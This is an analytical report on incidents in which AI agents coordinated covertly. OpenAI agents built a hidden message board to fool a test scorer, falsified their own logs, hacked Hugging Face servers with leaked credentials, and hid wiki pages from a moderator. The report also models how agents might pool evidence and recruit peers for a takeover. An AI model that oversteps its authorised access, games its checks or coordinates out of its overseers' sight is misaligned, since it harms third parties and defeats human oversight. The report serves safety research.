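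OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on Artifactory. Agents also left messages in other parts of the server and passed files through an outside storage service and through datasets on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. When OpenAI shut down the messaging on 20 July, it disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for it.

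The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of this activity. Between 10 and 13 July, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They used these, along with flaws in the company's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. The agents' messages stayed on the server, and a later set of agents found the board and adopted its conventions. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found credentials and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. So agents can pass on what they have learned even if they never run at the same time,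 as long as nobody deletes it.

### Names, replies, mailboxes and files

Nobody gave the agents a format for their messages, so they developed one as they went along. Nearly every message began with "zz", as the first one had. Most agents read the folder listing with a tool that sorted it in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top, above millions of other entries. PHASEONE10841 may have got the idea from an existing repository whose name started with the same letters.

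The agents also needed names, which they usually built from the name or number of their task, so readers could tell what the author was working on. This caused trouble when two agents had the same task. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with PHASEONE10841's assignment and a much larger budget. It deliberately chose a different name, which the investigators give as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the second half. Wijk and colleagues at first doubted that each name belonged to a single agent. Once they had a fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and found that the names were usually consistent. However, on 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically.

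A typical message gave its type (such as a question, an offer, an answer or an urgent alert), its author and often the intended reader. Questions often ended with a tag for the reader to put on its reply, so that the author could find the reply in the list. Agents could hold conversations this way. For example, one agent asked another, LIBRAW42535, for an attack that LIBRAW42535 seemed to have developed. LIBRAW42535 replied that its attack was for a different program, but offered to review the first agent's work and listed the details it would need. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 25,000 messages to particular recipients.

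As the list of messages grew, it became slow and awkward to read. On the evening of 9 July, when the listing had reached 14 megabytes, one agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it, and announced this on the board. Nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent, 23619E, ran into the same problem and seems to have come up with the same solution independently. It posted instructions, and a few minutes later tried to write to an agent with the same task, but that agent had no mailbox. That agent wrote to 23619E's mailbox about five hours after that, and later set up its own. Other agents then copied the idea. One inspected a mailbox that was seven minutes old, decided to adopt what it called a new convention, and eventually had 124 entries in its own. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had gone through mailboxes.

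Unlike the instances in Ashery and colleagues' naming game, agents on the board could explain a new convention and why it was useful. But the first mailbox failed even though it had been announced.

Files were harder to share than messages because folder names have a length limit. The agents converted each file into text, cut the text into pieces and posted each piece as a separate folder. A single file often took hundreds of folders, and many agents wrote programs to send and reassemble the files. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files, spread over more than a million entries, and decoded 4,489 of them. Over a thousand were damaged or incomplete.

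The agents also had rules for shared work. They named an "owner" for some tasks, and posted HOLD or VETO to stop others from acting. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write a particular file. When the file disappeared and B did not respond, agent D, which had a spare copy, hesitated to break the rule. It checked what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody vetoed it. When B returned, it thanked D. But the rules didn't always work this well. Another agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

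The messages were so compressed that the human investigators struggled to interpret them without a lot of context, yet other agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents already shared much of the context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. An agent that had just spent hours on an ExploitGym task would know what a flag and a target were, might have hit the same dead end as the agent that wrote the message, and would tend to abbreviate in the same way. Similarity therefore makes a crude channel more useful to these agents than it would be to dissimilar ones, and harder for a human overseer to follow.

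### Timed tests and a little-used German wiki

On 4 September, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that another large group of agents had been exchanging messages on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Anyone can edit the site, but it had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted about 18,000 messages there in six weeks under 3,700 names they had given themselves, or about five messages per name.

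The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and about 98.5% of the edits that the researchers traced came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. Many other companies use it too, so this would not be conclusive on its own. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident, but did not dispute that the agents were OpenAI's.

Unlike the ExploitGym agents, these had permission to use the web. They seem to have been working on research tasks that required looking things up, and OpenAI had tried to limit them to reading, but they found that some old wikis accepted their edits. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises what happened next. Agents made test edits on a practice page on 11 May and began posting lists of links to DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator took the lists for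 spam and removed them on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. Agents began to address one another, pool their answers and exchange ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

The agents' messages suggest that they shared answers because their tasks had a time limit, and an agent that found an answer on the wiki would not have to work it out. The tasks do not appear to have been impossible, which suggests that agents will look for one another even when they are only short of time.

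On 19 June the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ, so that they would be deleted last, and posted notices telling readers where to find them. This was a much more deliberate defence of a channel than the "zz" at the start of messages on Artifactory. Apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July, activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had ended the run.

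It isn't clear how thousands of agents settled on the same obscure wiki. They may have searched for sites of this kind and found the same one. Willison suggests instead that the agents were still in training, and that reinforcement learning taught the model about the wiki because agents that used it scored better. The wiki would then have been a focal point learned in training, and new instances could have gone straight there without having to reason about where the others might be. Willison had no confirmation of this from OpenAI, but it would fit what the company found about messages on Artifactory.

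Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within days, volunteers had found traces of what seemed to be the same kind of activity on sites other than DseWiki. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that they believed these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool that it hosts, and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that the site's owner, not OpenAI, had again made the discovery.

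### Offers to collaborate on GitHub

A third case involved a different company's model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

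One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing website GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used these, though this was more like picking up tools left behind than having a conversation. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories in one run, and describes the episode as separate agents forming a swarm.

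AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not specifically told them to stay off outside websites or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes did the same thing when they had the instructions they needed. AISI is also unsure how well the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. An agent that thought GitHub was part of the simulation might have considered its offer a legitimate part of the exercise.

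### Conditions that the cases share

In each case, many agents were working on similar tasks at the same time or within a few days of one another, so they had something worth exchanging and were likely to look in the same places. Most agents on the Artifactory board had different targets, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Agents with the same task sometimes formed smaller teams.

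In each case, the agents also shared a place where one could write and another could read. None of these places was meant for communication between agents. Artifactory supplied software, DseWiki was a website for human programmers, and GitHub is a public service that agents often have good reason to use. A channel can be very limited and still work. On Artifactory, agents sent whole programs just by creating and listing folders. A developer who isolates agents by blocking direct messages therefore also has to consider every shared system where an agent can leave a lasting trace.

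The agents also had reasons to seek help. On ExploitGym, the reason was usually an impossible task, and on the wiki, it was probably a deadline. The AISI agents, however, sometimes had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Difficulty makes contact more likely, but removing every broken task might not prevent it.

An agent must also suspect that others exist. PHASEONE10841 inferred this from traces of other agents' software installations, and agents that arrived later could read the messages. An agent that knows developers usually run the same test many times may not need such evidence. It could leave a note for other copies, assuming some will come along, much as the agent on GitHub addressed its offer to anyone working on the same challenge.

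These conditions come from a few cases that people happened to discover. A request that nobody answered would usually go unnoticed, so it is hard to say how often agents try to make contact and fail. The two largest cases are not fully independent, because both involved OpenAI's agents in overlapping months and both may reflect habits that the company's training had reinforced. The AISI case is much smaller, but it shows that agents built on another company's model can do something similar.

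These agents also risked little by making the first move. PHASEONE10841 asked an open question that any reader could see, but it already thought its task was impossible. An agent that wanted to propose a takeover would have to worry that a human or another agent might read the message and report it. Models have shown some ability to hide messages in ordinary text, which might reduce this risk. The agents on the board made little effort to hide from people, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs in their reasoning that they wanted to. They had not needed to hide in June either, when OpenAI's responders found agents using an improvised message board and let the evaluation continue.

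## How agents pool what they learn

To judge whether a takeover could succeed, a group of agents would need to know what access each of them has, how the developer's safeguards respond, how many others would join, and what would happen if they failed. In the coordination game, the agents' access and the developer's safeguards largely determine the success threshold t, and the consequences of failing are a large part of the cost of failure c. A single agent would rarely know all of this. Agents that share a channel can combine what they know, but they can also pass on mistakes. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents worked for days to get around a safeguard that did not exist.

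### What agents can look up and what they have to test

Some of this information is easy to get. An agent can list its own permissions, read the documents and code it has access to, and post what it finds. Agents could also easily share access on the board. OpenAI reports that on 10 July one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face login credentials and posted them, which made them available to every other agent that read the board.

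The consequences of failure are partly public. After the incident, OpenAI shut down everything that used the research model's family, locked up the weights, and stopped training and running models derived from it. Later models may well learn about this from their training data. The shutdown suggests that after a failed takeover attempt, every copy of a model could lose its future, including copies that had refused to take part. Staying out therefore protects an agent less than it does in the simple game, because the agent may still lose a great deal whenever the others try and fail.

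Agents can learn other facts only by testing. A document may describe a monitor that nobody has switched on, or leave out one that is running, and agents can't learn from any document how quickly a security team will react on a particular night. But a test may set off the alarm that the agents want to know about, and its result may soon be out of date. For example, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment once it understood how agents had used the software.

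Agents would probably find it hardest to learn how many others would join. An agent can ask, but the others have reasons to give misleading answers, and they may not know what they would do. Asking for help with a minor cheat would reveal who is willing to cheat, but that is weak evidence about who would join a takeover.

### How well models judge their own chances

Agents would also have to use this information to estimate their chance of success. No published test measures how well models do this for a takeover, but several measure how well they predict their success at ordinary tasks, and the results are mostly poor.

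In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. In a second experiment, they offered each model nine work contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if it solved the task and lost a dollar if it failed, and each model could solve about half the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after seeing its failures, and by the fifth contract it accepted about half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, so they did badly mainly because the estimates were too high.

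*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors on longer tasks. Three models attempted 100 software tasks, and another agent running the same model then estimated how likely each solution was to work. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of its solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents that saw only the task, before any attempt, tended to be slightly better at telling successes from failures than agents that saw the finished solution, though the difference was not statistically significant. Plausible-looking solutions may have reassured the agents that saw them.

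If an agent made GPT-5.2 Codex's error about a takeover, it would estimate a 73% chance of success when the true chance was 35%. With c = 0.7, it would join, although joining would be worth 0.35 − 0.7 = −0.35. Overconfident agents would therefore tend to act too early and fail, which could still do a lot of harm but would also warn developers. Barkan and colleagues similarly argue that models' poor knowledge of their own abilities limits the current risk from several kinds of misalignment, but they add that this knowledge could improve quickly.

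Predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed seems harder than predicting which tasks a model can usually complete. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) studies two small models acting in a simulated household. Before any special training, their early confidence predicted fairly well which tasks they usually completed. But when a model succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others, its confidence at the first step predicted the outcome no better than chance. AI systems conspiring to take over would need to predict the outcome of a particular attempt, since they might get only one.

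Models also misjudge how an attempt is going. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in simulated homes where actions sometimes failed or earlier progress was undone. The models often missed setbacks and reported progress when nothing had changed. As they went along, their forecasts of the final result improved, but they increasingly overestimated their current progress.

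Most of the evidence of overconfidence comes from models that are at least about a year old. Barkan and colleagues found that newer models were not generally better, although Claude models showed a trend of improvement. More recent models can also be too pessimistic. *AgentTime* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tended to overestimate how long they would take to complete 222 tasks.

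### The board's research into its own test

No one has observed agents jointly estimating the odds of a takeover. In the closest known case, agents used the board to research how to fool the ExploitGym scorer. This was similar in that many agents with partial information were trying to find out whether a forbidden plan would work.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent called c03220 posted a theory about how ExploitGym generated its flags. If the theory was right, any agent could work out its flag without breaking into its target. Another agent, V8SAME, later extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that it matched the theory's prediction. Every agent reading the board then had both the theory and the test result.

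But *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, defines success as both capturing the flag and satisfying an AI judge, which reads the record of the agent's actions to check that it used the intended flaw. Agents that knew this rule expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained any other way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned" because they expected the judge to find the evidence in its transcript.

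This was roughly what the agents knew when PHASEONE[big] arrived and asked the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, for its full notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research because it had a much larger budget, and posted its findings and unfinished projects over several messages. The notes saved PHASEONE[big] some work. It read that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected a piece of source code, so it decided not to check the code itself. PHASEONE10841 also told it that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", the board's term for a scorer that checks how an agent got its flag, and PHASEONE[big] planned its work around this.

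PHASEONE[big] pursued three possible solutions: replacing the target programs with versions the agents could break into as intended, altering the agents' transcripts, or interfering with the grading. Many agents were already working on these projects, but PHASEONE[big] thought there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began to divide up the work. In one early investigation, it listed the parts of the system it was examining, gave other parts to two agents, and asked one of them to report back.

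PHASEONE[big] eventually sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, so PHASEONE[big] influenced many agents it never wrote to. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

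Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run, but they ran no experiment to check this. The agents built easier versions of many target programs, but the researchers never saw them get the test to use one. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way past the scorer. It is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

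### Experiments that risked the agent's own task

A lone agent could not have answered some of the board's questions. An ExploitGym agent normally stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees what the scorer does next. Agent 49903 realised that the board let an agent arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. The agent that did so would gain nothing and might fail if something malfunctioned.

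Wijk and colleagues call a test a self-risking experiment when an agent risks failing its own task to gain information for others. The board used these experiments to investigate at least four questions.

| Question | Risk to the agent | What the board learned by 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| What does the scorer do after an agent submits? | Failing the task through a malfunction | The beginning of the command that runs the scorer |
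| If a target program goes down, will an easier version replace it? | Losing the target permanently | No known success |
| Can an agent make its own system reset? | Never running again | One method appeared to be fatal |
| Can an agent alter the record of its actions? | Losing the ability to act | It could falsify new entries, but had no known way to change old ones |

The scorer experiments began on 9 July. Several agents triggered false alarms during their own tests and had to apologise to the board. A few agents then sent back real results, but these showed only that something had read the flag. PHASEONE[big] later put a series of agents in charge of the project and had them recruit volunteers that were near the end of their budgets. Early on 11 July, after about a dozen agents had contributed suggestions or code, an agent called URI23816B submitted its task and sent back the beginning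 of the scorer's command. Later agents used this to design more precise experiments.

49903 did not take the risk itself. Near the end of its run, it had a more ambitious experiment ready, but it deleted the experiment a few minutes before submitting. It was more than 90% confident in the flags the board had already worked out, and it thought the experiment might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its task.

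In the reset experiment, an agent called 53927 agreed to try a method that might crash its system irreversibly, and promised to report the result. It never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents on the board had concluded from its silence that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. 53927 could not have learned this from its own experiment.

Agents trying to alter their records also seem to have learned from tests that caused some of them to stop running. On the evening of 9 July, one agent told the others to stop a test after the volunteers had stopped responding. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period around that time, though the investigators did not confirm that the test was the cause. In all, Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they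 examined, and all appeared to be small trials. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding on the board. They did not notice agents steering others towards the shared work while saving their own effort for their own tasks. However, posting a finding took an agent little effort, and many of the volunteers had little budget left or thought they were poisoned. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of what agents would do if they had a lot to lose.

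### The check that was not running

The agents were trying to fool an AI judge that OpenAI had not used. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags that they had learned to work out within hours of the board's creation. Instead, from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, they spent most of their effort on getting around the check. The attack had much the same purpose. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined it during the peak hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

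The agents' belief was reasonable, since the ExploitGym paper describes such a judge, but they wrongly assumed that OpenAI's version of the test included it. Agents that had read the paper came to the same conclusion, and newcomers could pick it up from the board without reading the paper. Some agents also warned newcomers not to look at their flags, to keep them from being poisoned. This discouraged the most direct test of the belief, which was to submit the flag and see the score, though an agent that submitted would normally have stopped before it learned the result. Later scorer experiments were meant to send a pass or fail back to the board, but none that Wijk and colleagues traced to the end did so.

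Theories on the board about system resets were also often wrong, but they did not last as long. An agent's system would sometimes crash and return to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent memory. Agents first suspected that their systems were running out of memory, but dropped this idea when others reported resets under light loads. One agent then decided that resets came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next. The reset did not come when predicted, and other agents quickly pointed this out. Another agent later made a similar forecast from the gap between two large waves of resets and persuaded several agents, apparently including URI23816B, to speed up their plans. The next wave came much later than forecast. Eventually an agent set up automatic logging, which gave the board exact reset times.

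These errors were easier to correct because any agent could see whether a predicted reset had happened, whereas the agents saw nothing that contradicted their belief about the scorer. Beliefs about safeguards against a takeover might last for the same reason, because an agent that avoids triggering a monitor gets no evidence about whether the monitor is running.

An imaginary safeguard might therefore deter agents for a long time, but when the agents on the board believed that a check would catch the simple form of cheating, they attempted much more harmful forms.

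### How much evidence a group really has

Pooling can change agents' decisions even when none of them has strong evidence. Suppose an agent thinks a takeover attempt has a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9. Five agents then report test results, each twice as likely if the attempt would succeed as if it would fail. Each result doubles the odds, so the five results multiply them by 32. The odds become 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%.

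With c = 0.7, this is enough to make joining worthwhile. One result would raise the probability only to 18%, and four would raise it to 64%. Five agents that started at 10% and had one result each would therefore all stay out if they decided alone, but might all join after sharing their results.

However, the calculation assumes that the results are independent. If all five agents had only read the same document, they would have one piece of evidence between them, and the correct estimate of the attempt's chance of success would be 18%. If they mistakenly counted it as five pieces, their estimate would be 78%.

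Agents' errors will often be partly related. Suppose n agents each estimate some quantity, such as t, and their errors are typically the same size. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If one estimate has a variance of σ², the average of all n has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

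m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors of the board's 1,200 or so agents had a correlation of 0.3, their estimates would be worth 1,200/(1 + 1,199 × 0.3), or about 3.3 independent ones. Nobody has measured the true correlation, so 0.3 is an illustration. At that correlation, ten agents' estimates would be worth about 2.7 independent ones, and no number of agents could provide more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33. If the correlation fell to 0.01, the 1,200 agents' estimates would be worth about 92 independent ones. A large group therefore gains far more by making its members' errors less alike than by adding members.

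Agreement between models can be weak evidence that they are right. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models, each from a different company, to predict success on tasks before anyone had attempted them, all three gave the same verdict on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared verdicts were correct. The models expected success far too often, so they mostly agreed on the same mistake. When the models instead looked for bugs in finished solutions, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of those shared verdicts were correct. Copies of a single model would probably share even more errors than these three did.

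Copies learned from the same data, so if a thousand of them read the ExploitGym paper, most will probably draw the same conclusion about the scorer, and each repetition will add almost no information. An experiment can add more because its result depends on the system being tested as well as on how the agent thinks. Agreement among copies could not have shown that c03220's theory about the flags was right, but V8SAME could check it against a real flag. Copies therefore gain the most from running different tests, as PHASEONE[big] seems to have recognised when it tried to reduce duplicate work. They may still misinterpret the results in the same way.

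Agents can also find it hard to tell how much evidence supports a claim. A newcomer that found a hundred messages about the strict scorer might take them for a hundred independent confirmations, even if the agents that wrote them had all relied on the same paper or on one another. The signatures that some agents later adopted could help show who wrote a message, but not what evidence its writer had.

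Agents planning a takeover could in principle avoid this by dividing up tests of the developer's safeguards, but each test would risk discovery. If each had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone, five tests would have a 23% chance of doing so, and twenty would have a 64% chance. A failed experiment on the board usually made one agent fail its task, whereas a failed test of the safeguards could lead the developer to shut down every copy of the model.

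## How one agent recruits another

The board's riskiest research depended on agents persuading other agents to join experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. Agents planning a takeover would face a similar problem, because they might lack the permissions to carry it out and would have to win over agents that had them. On the board, recruiters chose their targets with some care and argued with the ones that hesitated. But when the agents attacked Hugging Face, hundreds joined within hours, and most seem to have needed no persuading.

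### Choosing whom to ask

PHASEONE[big], the board's main coordinator, often delegated recruitment to agents that still had a long time to run. These recruiters looked for volunteers among agents that were close to the end of their budgets. This made sense because a recruiter, unlike a volunteer, has to be around to use the result of an experiment. Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

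Recruiters also sought out "poisoned" agents, which had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to fail them for it. The same reasoning led one agent to hold back another that was not poisoned. On 9 July, an agent, GSTX[big], announced that it could falsify part of the record of its actions, and another agent, DUPB, asked whether this could fake the capture of a flag. GSTX[big] said it could but told DUPB not to try it yet, because DUPB was not poisoned and still had a score worth protecting.

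A rough calculation shows why an agent's own prospects mattered so much. Suppose an agent has a probability q of passing its task, and an experiment would reduce that probability to zero but raise each of N other agents' chances by d. If the agent cares about another agent's success w times as much as its own, it should volunteer when wNd is greater than q. With w = 0.1, N = 300 and d = 0.1 percentage points, wNd is 3%, so an agent should refuse if its chance of passing is 50% and accept if it is 1%. This fits the behaviour of agent 49903, which thought its flag was very probably right and cancelled its experiment shortly before submitting.

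A recruiter can therefore look for agents with poor prospects or convince agents that their prospects are poor. The board's recruiters did both. They seem to have believed their own argument, but OpenAI was not running the check the agents feared, so the recruiters were asking agents to give up tasks they could have passed.

In an AI takeover, the equivalent targets would be systems that expected their developer to retire or retrain them soon, since they would have little to lose if the takeover failed. They might not be very useful recruits, though, because a developer about to retire a system may already have given its work and permissions to a newer one.

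### Making the request and giving a reason

A request on the board usually addressed one agent by name and mentioned something about its situation. For example, an agent called 62370 urged 53927 to try the reset experiment, from which 53927 never returned. 62370 told 53927 to make a backup and announce its exact method, pointed out that it would be risking only a small remaining budget, and promised that others would be watching the board.

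Recruiters had little to offer in return, because an agent whose run ends with the experiment can't collect a reward afterwards. Instead, they appealed to the benefit for everyone else. Wijk and colleagues also found a few trades between agents that expected to keep running. In one, two agents agreed to help maintain each other's modified target programs, so the work would survive if either agent crashed. A recruiter for a takeover could promise a share of the result, but this would attract only agents that expected to survive or cared about what happened after they were gone.

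Some requests went to the whole board, including the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a dataset there that it could not open without permission, and posted a request for help. Other agents searched for login credentials, and the next day one of them, 38148c, found some that worked. Its first thought was to report to MARB051, the agent that had probably given it the job.

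### Handling reluctance and obtaining a commitment

KAM1196A had promised to take down its own target program to test whether the system would replace it with an easier one. It reasoned at the time that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that "We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay the experiment by two hours, another agent, ARVO36861B, ended its reply with "please honor commit", having argued that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so would lose no score, while the result would save hundreds of others.

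KAM1196A was still reluctant, noting that the step was irreversible and that its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget. But it thought that "continuity and fairness" and the value of the information to other agents favoured going ahead, and it decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it then ran the experiment.

KAM1196A's promise gave ARVO36861B an extra argument. KAM1196A had agreed when the loss was still some way off, so when it had second thoughts, it had to weigh breaking its word as well as the experiment itself. ARVO36861B also judged KAM1196A's value too narrowly. On 11 July, KAM1196A developed one of the board's most advanced methods for falsifying its own record, so an agent with no apparent chance of passing could still be valuable to the group.

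EARLY[big] was an unusual target because it had a very large budget left. Other agents wanted it to submit its task early so that a hidden script could report on the scorer. EARLY[big] recognised that this would help the team but wondered whether submitting early "forfeits our chance?" The others told it to go ahead, in a message that included "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It gave in, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Its budget had not changed, but it had convinced itself that the budget was worth very little. That conclusion also rested on the mistaken belief about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how the experiment turned out.

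In another case, an agent authorised a test on the condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". The volunteer, which thought it was poisoned, noted that it had explicit approval if it accepted this condition, and that the team was asking for the test. It decided to run the test, and seems to have taken the warning mainly as permission rather than as a reason for caution.

These cases may overstate how often recruiters applied pressure, because the investigators relied on AI assistants to pick out noteworthy episodes from more than a thousand long transcripts. Requests that agents ignored would have seemed less noteworthy, and there is no count of them.

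### Joining without being asked

The attack on Hugging Face spread differently. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that about 20% were already involved in some way. This figure probably includes agents that were only preparing, since the investigators counted steps such as searching for exposed credentials as involvement.

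At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, 38148c found a way to make a Hugging Face server return private data. An agent called CURRENT repeated the attack and posted its version on the board. MARB051 then dropped its previous project, posted an alert and created a place to organise the work. Participation began to climb steeply at about 06:00, and over 90% of the 533 agents eventually joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents that first found the board during this period also joined very quickly.

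Only a minority of agents seem to have joined because another agent told them to. In the automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, an assignment or a division of labour was among the apparent reasons for 25. Assignments became more important for organising the work. An agent called LILY directed others into specialised "lanes", as did JAN183411, which first ran code on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00.

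CURRENT's post was persuasive in a way that a recruiter's argument could not be, because any agent could try the technique and see whether it worked. Every reader also knew that the others could test it. In the coordination game, evidence like this would lower everyone's estimate of the success threshold and bring that estimate closer to common knowledge. Agents could also see others taking part. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack, so an agent looking for something useful to do would have found most of the others working on it.

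Successful demonstrations and seeing other agents join reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to recruitment. Suppose each agent joins once the share already taking part exceeds its own threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If 20% are taking part, only the 20% with lower thresholds are willing, so no one else joins. Now suppose a successful demonstration lowers every threshold by ten percentage points. Participation rises to 30%, which makes 40% willing, and so on until everyone has joined. If the agents had seen the demonstration but not one another's reactions, participation would have stopped at 30%.

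The attack was easier to join than a takeover would be. An agent that used the technique could download data whether or not hundreds of others did the same, and each small success gave the others a reason to continue. A takeover attempt that needed half of all agents to act together might have no small successes until it was nearly over. If it did have one, such as an agent switching off a monitor unnoticed, then judging by the board, news of it could recruit other agents faster than any argument.

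### Agents that refused and agents that overrode their doubts

The agents generally knew that the attack was not part of their task. One observed, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, they found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

One agent saw that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious activity and refused to join at all. A different agent had obtained a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers. It didn't use the key because of the ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials to look around.

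More often, agents noticed the problem and carried on. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its task, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* highlights this reasoning and adds that the agents had begun to call themselves a "swarm". Peers' behavior is useful evidence about whether a plan works, but much weaker evidence about whether it is allowed, particularly when the peers are copies with the same dispositions. A message board also gives a biased picture of peers' opinions, because agents that join an attack post messages there and those that quietly stay out do not.

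The group could also restrain its members. One agent found login details for an email account on a computer the group had broken into, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent called 38148C vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, 38148C was the same agent that had found the way into Hugging Face that week.

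An agent that relies on its peers for ethical guidance will behave only as well as they do. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* points out that agents sometimes asked one another, rather than a person, what was allowed. When Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts, they found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what others were doing, but none that did so.

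### Experiments on invitations to collude

Emergence AI, a start-up that works on AI agents, has studied how groups of agents behave over longer periods. Its first study, published in May 2026, ran five simulated worlds for 15 days, four with one kind of model each and one with a mixture. Agents built on different models behaved very differently under the same rules, and Verdict reports that they committed theft and arson. Euronews (2026) reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, an intermediate number. The company suggested that mixing models might partly prevent the more extreme outcomes, although crime in the mixed world levelled off after seven agents had died.

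In September, Emergence AI followed this with eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Emergence AI found agents had little difficulty cooperating to evade safeguards and break out of their restrictions. This matches what happened on the board. But agents can cooperate without one persuading another, so a narrower experiment is needed to find out how they respond to an invitation.

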